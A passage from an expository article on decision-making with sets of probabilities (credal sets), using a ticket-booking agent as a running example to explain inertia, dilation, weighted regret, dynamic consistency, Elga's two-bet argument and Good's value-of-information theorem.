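| 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.43 | 65.7 | Flexible |
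| 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 61.8 | Train |
| 0.01 | 0.07 to 0.63 | 56.4 | Train |

The method needs no prior probabilities, and the set shrinks as records accumulate. With 60 strikes in 200 days, a cut of 0.15 leaves only strike chances from 0.24 to 0.37, and the agent buys Flexible.

### Too wide or too narrow

A designer who chooses a cut trades off two goals, which Löhr, Mohr and colleagues call *coverage* and *efficiency*. Coverage is how often the set contains the true distribution, and efficiency is 1 minus the average width of the probability intervals. The booking agent's set has an efficiency of 0.6, because the intervals for "strike" and "no strike" are both 0.4 wide. A set that allows every chance from 0 to 1 always contains the true distribution, but its efficiency is zero and it makes a maximin agent very cautious. A narrow set lets the agent be less cautious, but the agent's average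 payoff may fall below the minimum it calculated from the set. For example, if the true chance of a strike is 0.5, the agent that used a cut of 0.5 expects at least 65.7 from Flexible but gets 62.5 on average.

A narrow set based on a small sample can easily miss the truth. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues toss a simulated fair coin ten times and get six heads, so the best-fitting chance of heads is 0.6. Keeping only the values at least 0.9 times as likely as the best fit leaves roughly 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true value of 0.5. The relative likelihood of a fair coin is 0.82, so a threshold of 0.8 would have included it, but the set would have been wider. Every method faces this trade-off between including the truth and keeping the set narrow. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), which tests a newer method on images and text, also finds that sets that contain the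 truth more often usually have to be wider.

The cut is at least less arbitrary than some of the other numbers a designer has to choose. Löhr and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on risk-averse decisions that the resulting set can serve as a confidence region, a range built by a method that captures the truth in a known share of samples. With a single unknown chance and plenty of data, a cut of about 0.15 gives a set that contains the true chance roughly 95 per cent of the time. A designer can therefore decide how often the set may miss the true chance and derive the cut from that. The guarantee depends on the records being comparable to the day of the journey.

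### Conditioning member by member

Once an agent has a set, the standard way to revise it is *conditioning member by member*. The agent applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and collects the results. If it observes $E$, its new set is

$$C\mid E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E) : p\in C,\ p(E)>0\,\}.$$

The condition $p(E)>0$ removes any distribution under which the observation was impossible. The remaining distributions are like members of a committee who each learn as a single-probability agent would, without anyone comparing their track records.

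An agent has to keep the whole set to revise its beliefs, as an example from Halpern shows. A bag holds 100 marbles, each red, blue or yellow. One agent knows that at most 50 are blue and at most 50 are yellow. Another knows that there are as many blue marbles as yellow. The two agents have the same lower and upper probability for every event. Both then learn that a marble drawn from the bag is not red. The probability that it is blue is now exactly 1/2 for the second agent, but could be anything from 0 to 1 for the first. If the agents had stored only their lower and upper probabilities, they could not have worked out these different answers.

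### Intervals that never narrow

Conditioning member by member has two well-known failures. One of them, *inertia*, is that evidence can leave an interval exactly where it was.

Suppose the agent has no idea whether union leaders have already decided to strike, so its interval for this hypothesis, $H$, runs from 0 to 1. It then learns that the airline has cancelled all staff leave. Let $x$ be the probability that one member of the set gave $H$ beforehand. Let $e_1$ be the probability of the news if $H$ is true, and $e_0$ its probability if $H$ is false. By Bayes' rule, the member's new probability is

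$$p(H\mid E)=\frac{e_1x}{e_1x+e_0(1-x)}.$$

If $e_1$ and $e_0$ are both above zero, this rises continuously from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$. It therefore takes every value from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, so the new interval is the same as the old one.

The strength of the evidence makes no difference, because the set contains members that start low enough to stay near zero. If the news is 100 times as likely under $H$ as without it, a member that started at 1/101 ends at 1/2, and one that started at 1/9,901 ends at 0.01. The only exception is evidence that is impossible under one of the hypotheses. If the airline would never have cancelled leave unless $H$ were true, every member that started above zero moves to 1, and the member at zero drops out.

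Walley was untroubled by this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. An interval from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance, a trivial state from which he thought nobody should expect much. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that it is never a legitimate state of belief. Walley added that sets only slightly narrower can give reasonable results. For example, an agent that starts with 0.01 to 0.99 and learns the same news ends with about 0.50 to 0.9999. But the new lower limit depends on the old one, for which the agent has almost no evidence. If the old limit had been 0.001, the new one would have been 0.09.

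An agent whose set avoids probabilities of 0 and 1 can still fail to learn from evidence. Halpern (2013), in *Weighted regret-based likelihood*, considers an agent that knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3. It tosses the coin 20 times and gets 12 heads, which should make it favour the upper half of the range. But under each distribution in the set, the chance of heads is fixed at one value and the tosses are independent, so the results don't change the probability of heads on the next toss, and the interval stays at 1/3 to 2/3.

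More tosses do not help either. In another of Halpern's examples, the chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and 66 of the first 99 tosses land heads. Those results are $2^{33}$ (more than 8 billion) times as likely if the chance is 2/3, yet both members remain in the set. If the possible chances were 0 and 1, a single toss would eliminate one member, but if they were 0.005 and 0.995, it would eliminate neither. That difference is hard to defend when the two cases are almost identical.

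Inertia is appropriate, however, if the chance can vary from toss to toss. Suppose someone picks a new coin each time, always with a chance of heads between 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent knows nothing about how they choose. The agent then can't learn about the next toss from past ones, so its interval should not change. Similarly, whether a booking agent should learn from earlier strike days depends on whether the causes of strikes have stayed the same.

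### Weighting the distributions

If the source of the data is stable, Halpern and Leung propose giving each distribution a weight that depends on how well it fits. The weight is the relative likelihood again, this time compared with the best distribution in the set:

$$w_p=\frac{p(E)}{\max_{p'\in C}p'(E)}.$$

Every distribution starts with a weight of 1. After 12 heads in 20 tosses, the weights are:

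| Chance of heads | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.05 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.82 |

As the tosses continue, the weight of the true chance almost surely approaches 1 and the other weights approach 0. The order in which the agent receives the information does not matter.

These weights resemble second-order probabilities, but they need not add up to 1 and the agent does not average with them. Instead, it multiplies its regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight, and takes the option for which the largest result is smallest:

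$$\min_f\ \max_{p\in C}\ w_p\,\mathrm{reg}_p(f).$$

This rule is ordinary minimax regret if all the weights are 1, and expected utility if one distribution has all the weight. The agent therefore becomes less cautious gradually as its evidence improves.

Halpern and Leung's example of a delivery robot that has broken either one cupcake or ten shows how weighting the probabilities can change a decision. Before the robot learns anything, checking the cupcakes has the lowest worst-case regret, 4,999, compared with 10,000 for continuing or going back. A passer-by then tells the robot that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of the ten-cupcake case falls to 0.39. This reduces the worst-case weighted regret of continuing to about 3,900, and the robot continues. Updating each probability separately, without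 weights, would have kept both cases in the set and left the choice unchanged.

The same thing can happen with a ticket. Suppose the booking agent, with its set from 0.1 to 0.5, obtains records of 20 comparable days with strikes on 3 of them. It compares tickets under each strike chance, as before:

| Ticket | Worst regret before | Worst weighted regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 15 | 0.6 |
| Saver | 10.5 | 4.6 |
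| Flexible | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Train | 25 | 21.3 |

The agent switches from Flexible to Basic. A single-probability agent that had given the two forecasts equal weight would also buy Basic, since the records would lower its probability of a strike from 0.3 to 0.10. A maximin agent that conditions each probability in its set separately would still buy the train ticket, as it would have without the records.

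Unlike an evenly spread second-order probability, relative likelihood does not depend on whether the agent describes a strike by its chance or by the odds against it. But under weighted regret, as under ordinary regret, adding an option can change which of the others the agent chooses.

A simpler remedy, which works with any decision rule, is to drop the distributions whose weight falls below a threshold and treat the rest equally. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed such a rule. With a threshold of 0.1, the coin's interval narrows from 1/3–2/3 to roughly 0.36–0.67. The booking agent's interval narrows to 0.1–0.37, and under maximin it now buys Flexible. Halpern and Leung object that the threshold is an extra and somewhat arbitrary parameter. Halpern says it measures how conservative the agent is, since a higher threshold speeds up learning but makes the agent more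 likely to discard the true distribution. If the agent discards distributions permanently, an unlucky early run can do lasting damage, so it should use its full records each time to decide again which ones to drop.

Both remedies can mislead an agent that starts with complete ignorance. Suppose the agent's interval for whether the union leaders have decided to strike runs from 0 to 1, and it receives news that is 100 times as likely if they have. A threshold of 0.1 leaves an interval from 0.91 to 1. But if such decisions are rare, say one in a thousand, the correct probability after the news is only 0.09. The threshold removes the members that started with a low probability of a strike, because they also made the news unlikely, and so the agent neglects how rare the event was. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, raise a related concern about *contraction*,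 in which an interval narrows whatever the agent learns, "as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". They prove that conditioning member by member cannot contract an interval from 0 to 1, so the rule's inertia also protects the agent from this error.

### How a message can widen an interval

The other failure is *dilation*, in which an interval widens no matter what the agent observes. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Roger White, the agent knows nothing about a claim $X$. Someone who knows whether $X$ is true covers the markings on a fair coin, then labels the heads side with whichever of "$X$" and "not $X$" is true and the tails side with the other. The person tosses the coin, and the agent sees it land with "$X$" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

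Let $x$ be the probability that a member of the set gives to $X$. The agent can see "$X$" in two ways. Either $X$ is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability $x/2$, or $X$ is false and it landed tails, which has probability $(1-x)/2$. These add up to 1/2, so

$$p(\text{heads}\mid \text{“}X\text{” up})=\frac{x/2}{1/2}=x.$$

The same reasoning gives $1-x$ if "not $X$" is facing up. Because $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of heads goes from exactly 1/2 before the toss to anywhere from 0 to 1 afterwards, whichever message the agent sees.

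Weighting the distributions does not help here. Each message had probability 1/2 under every distribution, so all the weights stay at 1. Halpern and Leung note that their method always agrees with conditioning each distribution separately when the observation is equally likely under every distribution.

Dilation does not require such an elaborate coin. In an old puzzle that Halpern discusses, a fair lottery has chosen one of three prisoners, A, B and C, for a pardon. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer answers "B". If A is the lucky one, the jailer could have named either B or C, and A does not know how he would choose. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that he would name B. Then A's chance of a pardon, given the answer, is

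$$\frac{\alpha/3}{\alpha/3+1/3}=\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

which runs from 0 to 1/2 as $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The answer "C" gives the same range. A began with a chance of exactly 1/3. Halpern considers the widening arguably acceptable, since it comes from real ignorance about the jailer.

For a booking agent, the jailer could be an anonymous post about the strike. Suppose the agent has good records that put the chance of a strike at 0.3, and so plans to buy Flexible, which is worth 71.5. It then reads a post by someone whose honesty and knowledge it cannot judge. If $s$ is the probability of a post predicting a strike when one is coming, and $t$ is the probability of the same post when none is, the chance of a strike after reading it is

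$$\frac{0.3s}{0.3s+0.7t}.$$

Because $s$ and $t$ are unknown, this could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could the chance after a post predicting no strike. Flexible's lower expectation falls to 40, so the maximin agent buys the train ticket whichever post it reads. It abandons its plan because of a message that might be worthless, and an agent that foresaw this might refuse to read the post even if it were free.

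### The reflection dispute

White used his coin and the *reflection principle* to argue that sets of probabilities are irrational. The principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen formulated in 1984, requires a person's present belief to match what they expect to believe later. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will make them 70 per cent confident of rain should be 70 per cent confident now. In White's case, the agent knows that its interval for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever it sees, so the principle requires that interval already. But the coin is fair, so the chance of heads is 1/2.

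A single-probability agent never faces this conflict. Whatever probability $x$ it gives to $X$, its expected later probability for heads is

$$\tfrac12x+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12.$$

The same calculation holds for each member of a credal set, and only the interval breaks the principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Joyce replies that the interval only summarizes the agent's belief, which is the whole set. After the agent sees "$X$", every member of the set assigns probability 1 to the claim that the coin landed heads if and only if $X$ is true, whereas after "not $X$" every member assigns that claim probability 0. These are different beliefs, although both give heads an interval from 0 to 1, so the agent has no single future belief to adopt in advance.

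The difference matters if the agent later finds out whether $X$ is true. If it saw "$X$" and then learns that $X$ is true, it can conclude that the coin landed heads. An agent that had ignored the message and stayed at 1/2 would have lost this information. The reply is persuasive as an account of what the agent believes, but it helps less when the agent must bet on heads before it learns anything more, because a maximin agent would then act in the same overcautious way after either message. Topey also rejects Joyce's defence in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, arguing that Joyce's account and the reflection principle together can lead to inconsistent beliefs. On Topey's view, supporters of sets must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept exact probabilities in White's case.

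The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele agree with Joyce that an interval does not capture the whole belief. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, they also examine two ways to avoid or reduce dilation: changing the updating rule, or allowing only sets that cannot dilate. Both have drawbacks in White's example. A rule that kept the chance of heads at 1/2 would have to disregard the message. A ban on sets that dilate would prevent the agent from being certain that the coin is fair while having no view about $X$, even though its evidence supports exactly that combination. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) instead places constraints on the set as a whole, aiming to solve both inertia and the conflict with reflection.

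Pedersen and Wheeler question the intuition that makes the puzzle seem absurd, namely that the message has nothing to do with how the coin landed. In White's example, heads and the message are independent only under a distribution in which $X$ has a probability of exactly 1/2. The message "$X$" is strong evidence of heads if that probability is 0.9, and of tails if it is 0.1. The puzzle leads readers to assume that the events are independent, although they are dependent under nearly every distribution in the set. If they were independent under every distribution, the chance of heads would stay at 1/2.

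Pedersen and Wheeler also tried to state exactly when dilation occurs, but Nielsen and Stewart show in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that Pedersen and Wheeler's general results are false. The simpler point still holds because it follows from the definition of independence. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman had also already proved in 1993 that dilation requires some distributions in which the events are positively related and others in which they are negatively related.

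The designer of a booking agent can put this to use by narrowing the connections the agent allows for between posts and strikes. The anonymous post caused trouble because the agent allowed for every possible connection. If the agent had grounds to think that such posts are equally common whether or not a strike is coming, then $s=t$, and the chance of a strike would stay at 0.3. If it knew only that posts predicting a strike are at least as common before strikes as at other times, then $s\ge t$. The interval would still widen, but only to 0.3–1 after a post predicting a strike and to 0–0.3 after one predicting none. A maximin agent would buy the train ticket in the first case and Flexible in the second, so the post would at least affect the purchase in a sensible direction.

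## Can such an agent keep to a plan?

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still wants to carry out its original plan after learning something it had planned for. A maximin agent that drops its plan to buy Flexible after reading an anonymous post, whatever the post predicts, lacks this property. Grünwald and Halpern state the requirement in terms of preferences. If the agent will prefer one plan to another no matter what it learns, it should already prefer that plan before it learns anything.

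A single-probability agent always meets this condition. For an observation $E$ that may or may not occur, its expected utility for a plan $f$ is

$$EU_p(f)=p(E)\,EU_p(f\mid E)+p(\text{not }E)\,EU_p(f\mid \text{not }E).$$

A plan that does better than another in both cases must therefore do better on average. The argument fails for maximin because the distribution that is worst for the plan as a whole may not be the worst after each observation.

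### A reversal on Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow, gives a simple example. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. The agent then chooses between a bet on "blue or yellow" and a bet on "red or yellow". Before the agent is told, the lower expectations of the two bets are 2/3 and 1/3, so it plans to take "blue or yellow".

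Suppose it hears that the ball is not yellow. If $b$ is the probability that a member of the credal set gave to blue, conditioning member by member produces

$$p(\text{blue}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{b}{\tfrac13+b},\qquad p(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{\tfrac13}{\tfrac13+b}.$$

As $b$ goes from 0 to 2/3, the probability of blue rises from 0 to 2/3 and the probability of red falls from 1 to 1/3. The lower expectations are now as follows:

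| What the agent has heard | "Blue or yellow" | "Red or yellow" | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2/3 | 1/3 | "Blue or yellow" |
| Not yellow | 0 | 1/3 | "Red or yellow" |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | None |

Whatever the agent hears, it will consider "red or yellow" at least as good, yet at the start it prefers "blue or yellow". (If it may choose at random, it will toss a coin between the bets after hearing "not yellow", which also departs from the plan.)

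The original bet was attractive because it contained a hedge. Blue and yellow balls always add up to sixty, so a shortage of one means a surplus of the other. Once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, it still takes into account a possible shortage of blue balls but no longer counts the matching surplus of yellow ones. If it switches bets at this point, it ends up with the payoffs of "red or yellow", which it valued at only 1/3 beforehand.

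The reversal comes from maximin, not from the set alone. Suppose an agent prefers one bet to another only when every distribution favours it, as Walley and Bewley proposed. The averaging argument then applies to each distribution separately, so the agent's preferences can't reverse in this way. It is undecided between the two bets both before and after hearing "not yellow". Grünwald and Halpern note that Walley showed that conditioning is the right way to update for this kind of preference.

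### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider's remedy is to require the set to be *rectangular*. This means that combining one member's probabilities for the possible observations with other members' probabilities for what follows each observation always gives a distribution that is also in the set. The worst case for a plan then combines the worst cases after each observation, so the agent's later choices agree with its plan. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, with a rectangular set, choosing by maximin after each observation gives a plan that is also best when judged in advance, whatever the utilities. Epstein and Schneider prove a converse for their setting, that dynamically consistent preferences fit maximin with some rectangular set.

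The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular. The chance that the ball is not yellow lies between 1/3 and 1, and so does the chance that it is red given that it is not yellow. In the original set these two numbers always multiply to 1/3, the known chance of red. Making the set rectangular lets them vary separately, so the chance of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1.

With the enlarged set, "blue or yellow" has a lower expectation of 0 and "red or yellow" still has 1/3. The agent therefore prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never changes its mind. But it has become consistent by discarding the fact that thirty of the ninety balls are red, and it no longer makes the common choices that the original set helped to explain.

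The remedy leaves the original set unchanged if that set is already rectangular for the information the agent will receive. This would be the case if someone were going to tell the agent whether the ball is red, because the chance of red is fixed and any split between blue and yellow is possible.

A booking agent may also have information of this kind. Suppose it can wait to hear whether pay talks have broken down. It puts the chance of a breakdown between 0.2 and 0.5, and the chance of a strike after a breakdown between 0.5 and 1. It rules out a strike if the talks don't break down, and it lets the two chances vary separately within their ranges. The overall chance of a strike is still between 0.1 and 0.5. The best plan is to buy the train ticket if the talks break down and Basic if they don't. In the worst case this plan is worth 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × 100 = 82.5, and the agent will still choose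 to follow it whatever it hears.

### Carrying forward what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, keeps the set as it is and changes how the agent updates. As Aryal and colleagues describe it, the agent attaches a number, called an *offset*, to each distribution. The offset records the value of possibilities that an observation has ruled out.

After observing $E$, the agent keeps each distribution's probabilities for the states in $E$, without scaling them up to add to 1. It moves the plan's expected value in all other states into the offset. Under a distribution $p$, the plan is then worth

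$$\underbrace{\sum_{s\in E}p(s)\,u(f(s))}_{\text{still possible}}+\underbrace{\sum_{s\notin E}p(s)\,u(f(s))}_{\text{offset}}.$$

The total is the plan's original expected utility under $p$. A final step rescales the values so that a sure 0 scores 0 and a sure 1 scores 1, but this changes nothing in the urn example.

After the agent hears "not yellow", the two extreme distributions give these values:

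| Blue balls in the urn | Probability kept for red | Probability kept for blue | Offset from yellow | "Blue or yellow" | "Red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Sixty | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

"Blue or yellow" is still worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is still worth 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan. It also keeps the information that the chance of red was 1/3.

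The same method stops the booking agent from overreacting to the anonymous post. Suppose the agent considers taking the train after this post and buying Flexible after the opposite one. In the worst case, this post appears only when no strike is coming. The agent would then take the train on days without a strike and hold Flexible on days with one, for an average of 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 40 = 57.5. Buying Flexible after either post is worth 71.5, so the agent does that.

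The drawback is that the agent's choice depends on things that can no longer happen. Suppose the bets had been on blue alone and red alone, so that a yellow ball paid nothing. After hearing "not yellow", the agent would choose red, which guarantees 1/3 where blue guarantees 0. In the original example it chooses the bet that now wins only on blue, even though the remaining possibilities and payoffs are the same in both cases. Someone who thinks that only the remaining possibilities should matter will find this hard to accept. A defender can reply that the guarantee of 2/3 belonged to the whole plan, and that an agent can't have the guarantee if it drops the plan halfway through. The agent also has the practical burden of keeping track of what its plan would have delivered in cases that never arose.

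### Foresight and resolute choice

An agent can also keep its set of probabilities and the usual updating, and deal with the problem when it chooses. One way is *foresight*: the agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now. The booking agent predicts that it will buy the train ticket, worth 65, if it reads the post, and Flexible, worth 71.5, if it doesn't. It therefore refuses to read the post, and would give up as much as 6.5 points to avoid reading it.

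This is strange behaviour for an agent that is meant to gather information for its user. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, a single-probability agent can expect to benefit from new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dilation undermines this result to some extent for agents with credal sets.

The other way is *resolute choice*, in which the agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later choose differently. A resolute booking agent can read the post and still buy Flexible. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, arguing that people who keep their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who reconsider. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, is unconvinced. If an agent doesn't mind breaking its plans, Elga sees no more reason for a basic rule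 against breaking plans than for one against breaking mirrors.

Elga's objection is stronger against a person than against software that acts for someone else. The user has a reason to want the plan kept, because a resolute agent guarantees 71.5 on average and one that reconsiders guarantees only 65. A designer can make the agent keep to its plan without relying on its willpower. But a plan covers only what the agent foresaw. If the airline goes bankrupt, the agent needs a new plan, so its designer has to distinguish messages that the plan allowed for from real surprises.

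### When the bookie moves

Grünwald and Halpern explain the conflict between plans and later choices with two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In the first, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before the agent makes its observation, and the agent does best to follow the best plan made in advance. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing the same observation as the agent, and the agent does best to condition each distribution in the set on that observation and then apply maximin to the updated set.

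An early bookie has to choose the number of blue balls in the urn before anyone draws, and "blue or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever the number. A late bookie can wait for the announcement "not yellow" and then choose an urn with no blue balls, which makes the bet worthless. Neither game gives the agent a reason to change its strategy partway through. The agent seems inconsistent when it plans for an early bookie and then acts as if it faced a late one. Information can hurt the agent when the bookie is late, because the bookie learns it too and may make better use of it.

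A designer can check which bookie's game a case resembles. Whoever filled a real urn did so before the draw, and an anonymous poster's honesty doesn't depend on what the agent has just read. Both cases resemble the game with the early bookie, so the agent should keep to its plan. A seller who sees the same strike news as the agent and then sets the refund terms is closer to the late bookie.

Grünwald and Halpern also prove that, under one condition, an agent planning in advance can ignore a message and still have a best plan. The condition is that, for every probability of a strike that the set allows, the set contains a distribution with that probability under which the message and the strike are independent. The anonymous post meets this condition, because the agent cannot rule out that such posts are equally common whether or not a strike is coming.

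The condition still holds if the agent knows that posts predicting a strike are *at least* as common before strikes as at other times, since they might be equally common. An agent that updates in the usual way would act on these posts, but the best plan made in advance would be to ignore them. When the chance of a strike is 0.3, planning to switch from Flexible to the train is worthwhile only if the posts are at least about 1.9 times as common before strikes as at other times.

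In other cases, the best plan neither ignores the information nor conditions on it. Grünwald and Halpern's example is a version of the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, the contestant picks a door, and the host opens another to reveal a goat. The contestant does not know how the host chooses when both other doors hide goats, and switching carries a tiny penalty. The best plan made in advance is to always switch. A contestant who ignores what the host did will stay with the original door, and one who conditions each probability in the set on it and then applies maximin will switch slightly less than half the time.

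### Elga's two bets

An agent can also run into trouble when it learns nothing and simply makes two decisions in a row. In Elga's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells with a coin of unknown bias, someone offers the agent two bets, one straight after the other:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both bets | 5 | 5 |

The agent cares only about money and values each extra unit equally. It knows that both offers are coming and that its beliefs about the coin will not change between them. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position will accept at least one bet, because refusing both gives up a sure gain of 5. A single-probability agent always accepts at least one. It takes Bet A if its probability of heads is below 0.6 and Bet B if it is above 0.4, and every probability satisfies at least one of these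 conditions.

Elga then argues that no acceptable rule for credal sets gives the same result. Permissive rules, such as E-admissibility, let the agent refuse each bet, and therefore both. An agent could act on the midpoint of its interval, but it would then have exact betting prices, and it used a set because the evidence did not support anything so exact. It could narrow its set to fit each choice, but then putting on a rain poncho would make it more confident of rain.

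The agent might instead adopt a rule that requires it to accept Bet B once it has refused Bet A. Elga replies by comparing two situations in which Sally, who cares only about money, is offered Bet B. In the first she has just refused Bet A, and in the second she was never offered it. Bet B has the same consequences for her in both, so Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept it in the first and allow her to refuse it in the second.

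Maximin seems to fail the test as well. If the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, each bet alone has a lower expectation of −10, and refusing is worth 0. An agent that considers the offers one at a time, without knowing that another is coming, therefore takes neither. But an agent that knows about both can work out what it would do about Bet B:

| Lower expectation | Accept Bet B | Refuse Bet B |
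|---|---|---|
| After accepting Bet A | 5 | −10 |
| After refusing Bet A | −10 | 0 |

The agent will make the same choice on Bet B as on Bet A. It is therefore choosing between a sure 5 from taking both bets and 0 from taking neither, so it takes both.

Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Chandler proves the general result in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. If the lowest probability of heads in the set is above 0.4, Bet B is attractive by itself, so an agent that refuses Bet A will accept Bet B. If the lowest probability is 0.4 or less, refusing Bet A has a lower expectation of at most 0 and accepting it has a lower expectation of at least 5, so the agent accepts Bet A. Either way, the agent does not refuse both bets. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs, expects to remember its first choice and expects to follow maximin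 again.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga accepts that maximin escapes the original criticism. But he points out that the rule has other drawbacks, including that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, as Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2004.

The defence does not cover every rule. Chandler proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance still allow an agent to refuse both bets, even when it has full foresight. These rules don't determine what the agent will do about Bet B, so it cannot predict its own choice. Chandler also questions whether refusing both bets is as irrational as Elga thinks. Accepting both is better than refusing both however the coin lands, but the agent never faces a direct choice between those two options.

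Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, disputes the assumption that the agent can predict its own choices. Mahtani argues that when people have no exact probability for something, they tend to decide on a whim whether to accept a bet, and might easily have decided differently on the same evidence, so they can't count on accepting Bet B later. This is a good objection to maximin as a description of people. It is much weaker against a program that calculates lower expectations from a stored set, because the program will give the same answer each time. It could still apply to an agent that asks a language model for a fresh judgement at each step, if the model's answers vary.

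Bradley and Steele respond to Elga more directly in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), arguing that his requirements are too strong and that an agent with a credal set can make reasonable sequences of decisions without meeting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that merely permit an agent to refuse both bets. They also compare imprecise beliefs with goods that a person cannot rank against each other. Such goods cause similar problems in sequences of choices, yet few people would conclude that people must be able to rank everything.

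The comparison is a fair defence of imprecise beliefs, but it is less helpful to a user whose agent has just turned down a guaranteed gain, especially since the agent could foresee the loss.

### Many small purchases

A booking agent will probably never be offered Elga's bets, but it may be offered purchases that combine in the same way. Suppose a maximin agent with the original credal set buys the train ticket, and just afterwards the 100-point strike voucher unexpectedly goes on sale for 20 points. At the lowest strike probability in the set, the voucher is worth only 10 points, so the agent refuses it and the user ends up with 65. If the agent had known the voucher was coming, it would have bought Basic and then the voucher, giving the user 80 points whether or not there was a strike.

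A single-probability agent doesn't need this foresight. If it puts the chance of a strike at 0.3, the voucher is worth 30 points, so it buys the voucher whichever ticket it holds. When utilities add up across purchases, expected utilities do too, and the agent can consider each purchase separately. Lower expectations add up only if the same distribution is the worst case for every purchase. Considering tickets separately is therefore harmless if they all lose value when a strike becomes more likely. It can lead to worse choices when one purchase protects against a loss on another.

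An agent that makes hundreds of small purchases rarely knows which offers are coming, so it can't rely on foresight. Its designer can have it record what the user already holds and evaluate each new offer together with those holdings. The agent can also delay purchases that depend on the same unknown and decide on them together. These measures help only with purchases the agent knows about, and the record comes too late to help if the agent has already bought a train ticket it can't exchange.

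An agent could also use minimax regret for small purchases. It would then accept each of Elga's bets even without knowing about the other, because it could lose 10 by accepting and miss out on 15 by refusing. It would buy the voucher too, since it could lose 10 points by buying and miss out on 30 by refusing. When the only choice is whether to accept a single offer, the rule amounts to acting on the midpoint of the interval, so Elga's complaint about exact prices applies. That complaint matters more for a theory of perfect rationality than for routine purchases, where an agent that keeps refusing offers one at a time can miss many small, certain gains.

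## When should the agent ask the user or defer?

An agent that is unsure what to buy can look for more information first, and the user is often the best source. The agent can ask a question and then choose for itself, or it can *defer* by proposing a purchase for the user to accept or reject. Good's theorem about free information shows that asking is harmless for a single-probability agent if the question is free.

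### Good's theorem

Information is free in Good's sense if getting it changes neither the agent's options nor their utilities. Suppose the booking agent gives each strike forecast a weight of one half and can find out for free which forecaster is right. If it buys now, its best choice is Flexible, worth 71.5. If it finds out first, it buys Basic (worth 90) when the optimist is right and the train ticket (worth 65) when the pessimist is right. The average is 77.5, so the information is worth 6 points.

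In general, if $E$ runs over the possible observations,

$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f EU_p(f\mid E)\ \ge\ \max_f \sum_E p(E)\,EU_p(f\mid E).$$

The right-hand side is the value of choosing one option now, before observing anything. The left-hand side is the value of observing first and then choosing the best option. The left-hand side can't be smaller, because the agent can still take the option it would have taken without the observation. It is larger if some observation would make a different option strictly better.

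The theorem holds only on average. If the agent learns that the pessimist is right, for example, the best it can expect falls from 71.5 to 65. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain to update by Bayes' rule and then maximise expected utility. And some information that costs no money is not free in Good's sense. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone deciding whether to read a detective novel when a friend offers to name the murderer. Knowing the answer would make the book less enjoyable.

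### When a maximin agent would rather not know

The theorem fails for maximin. In White's coin example, dilation widens the agent's probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1, whichever message it sees. Suppose a bet costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before the message, the bet is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the agent would accept it. After either message, the bet's lower expectation is −0.4, so the agent refuses it and gets nothing. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid the message.

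Bradley and Steele explain a similar case by treating the credal set as a committee. Two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in all, and a fair coin decides which urn someone will draw from. Before deciding whether to bet on black, the committee can learn which urn the coin picked. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another is sure that they are in the second. Each would welcome the information if acting alone, because Good's theorem applies to each member. But both know that the committee uses maximin and will refuse the bet once it learns the urn, because one of them will expect to lose whichever urn it is. They therefore agree that the committee should not find out.

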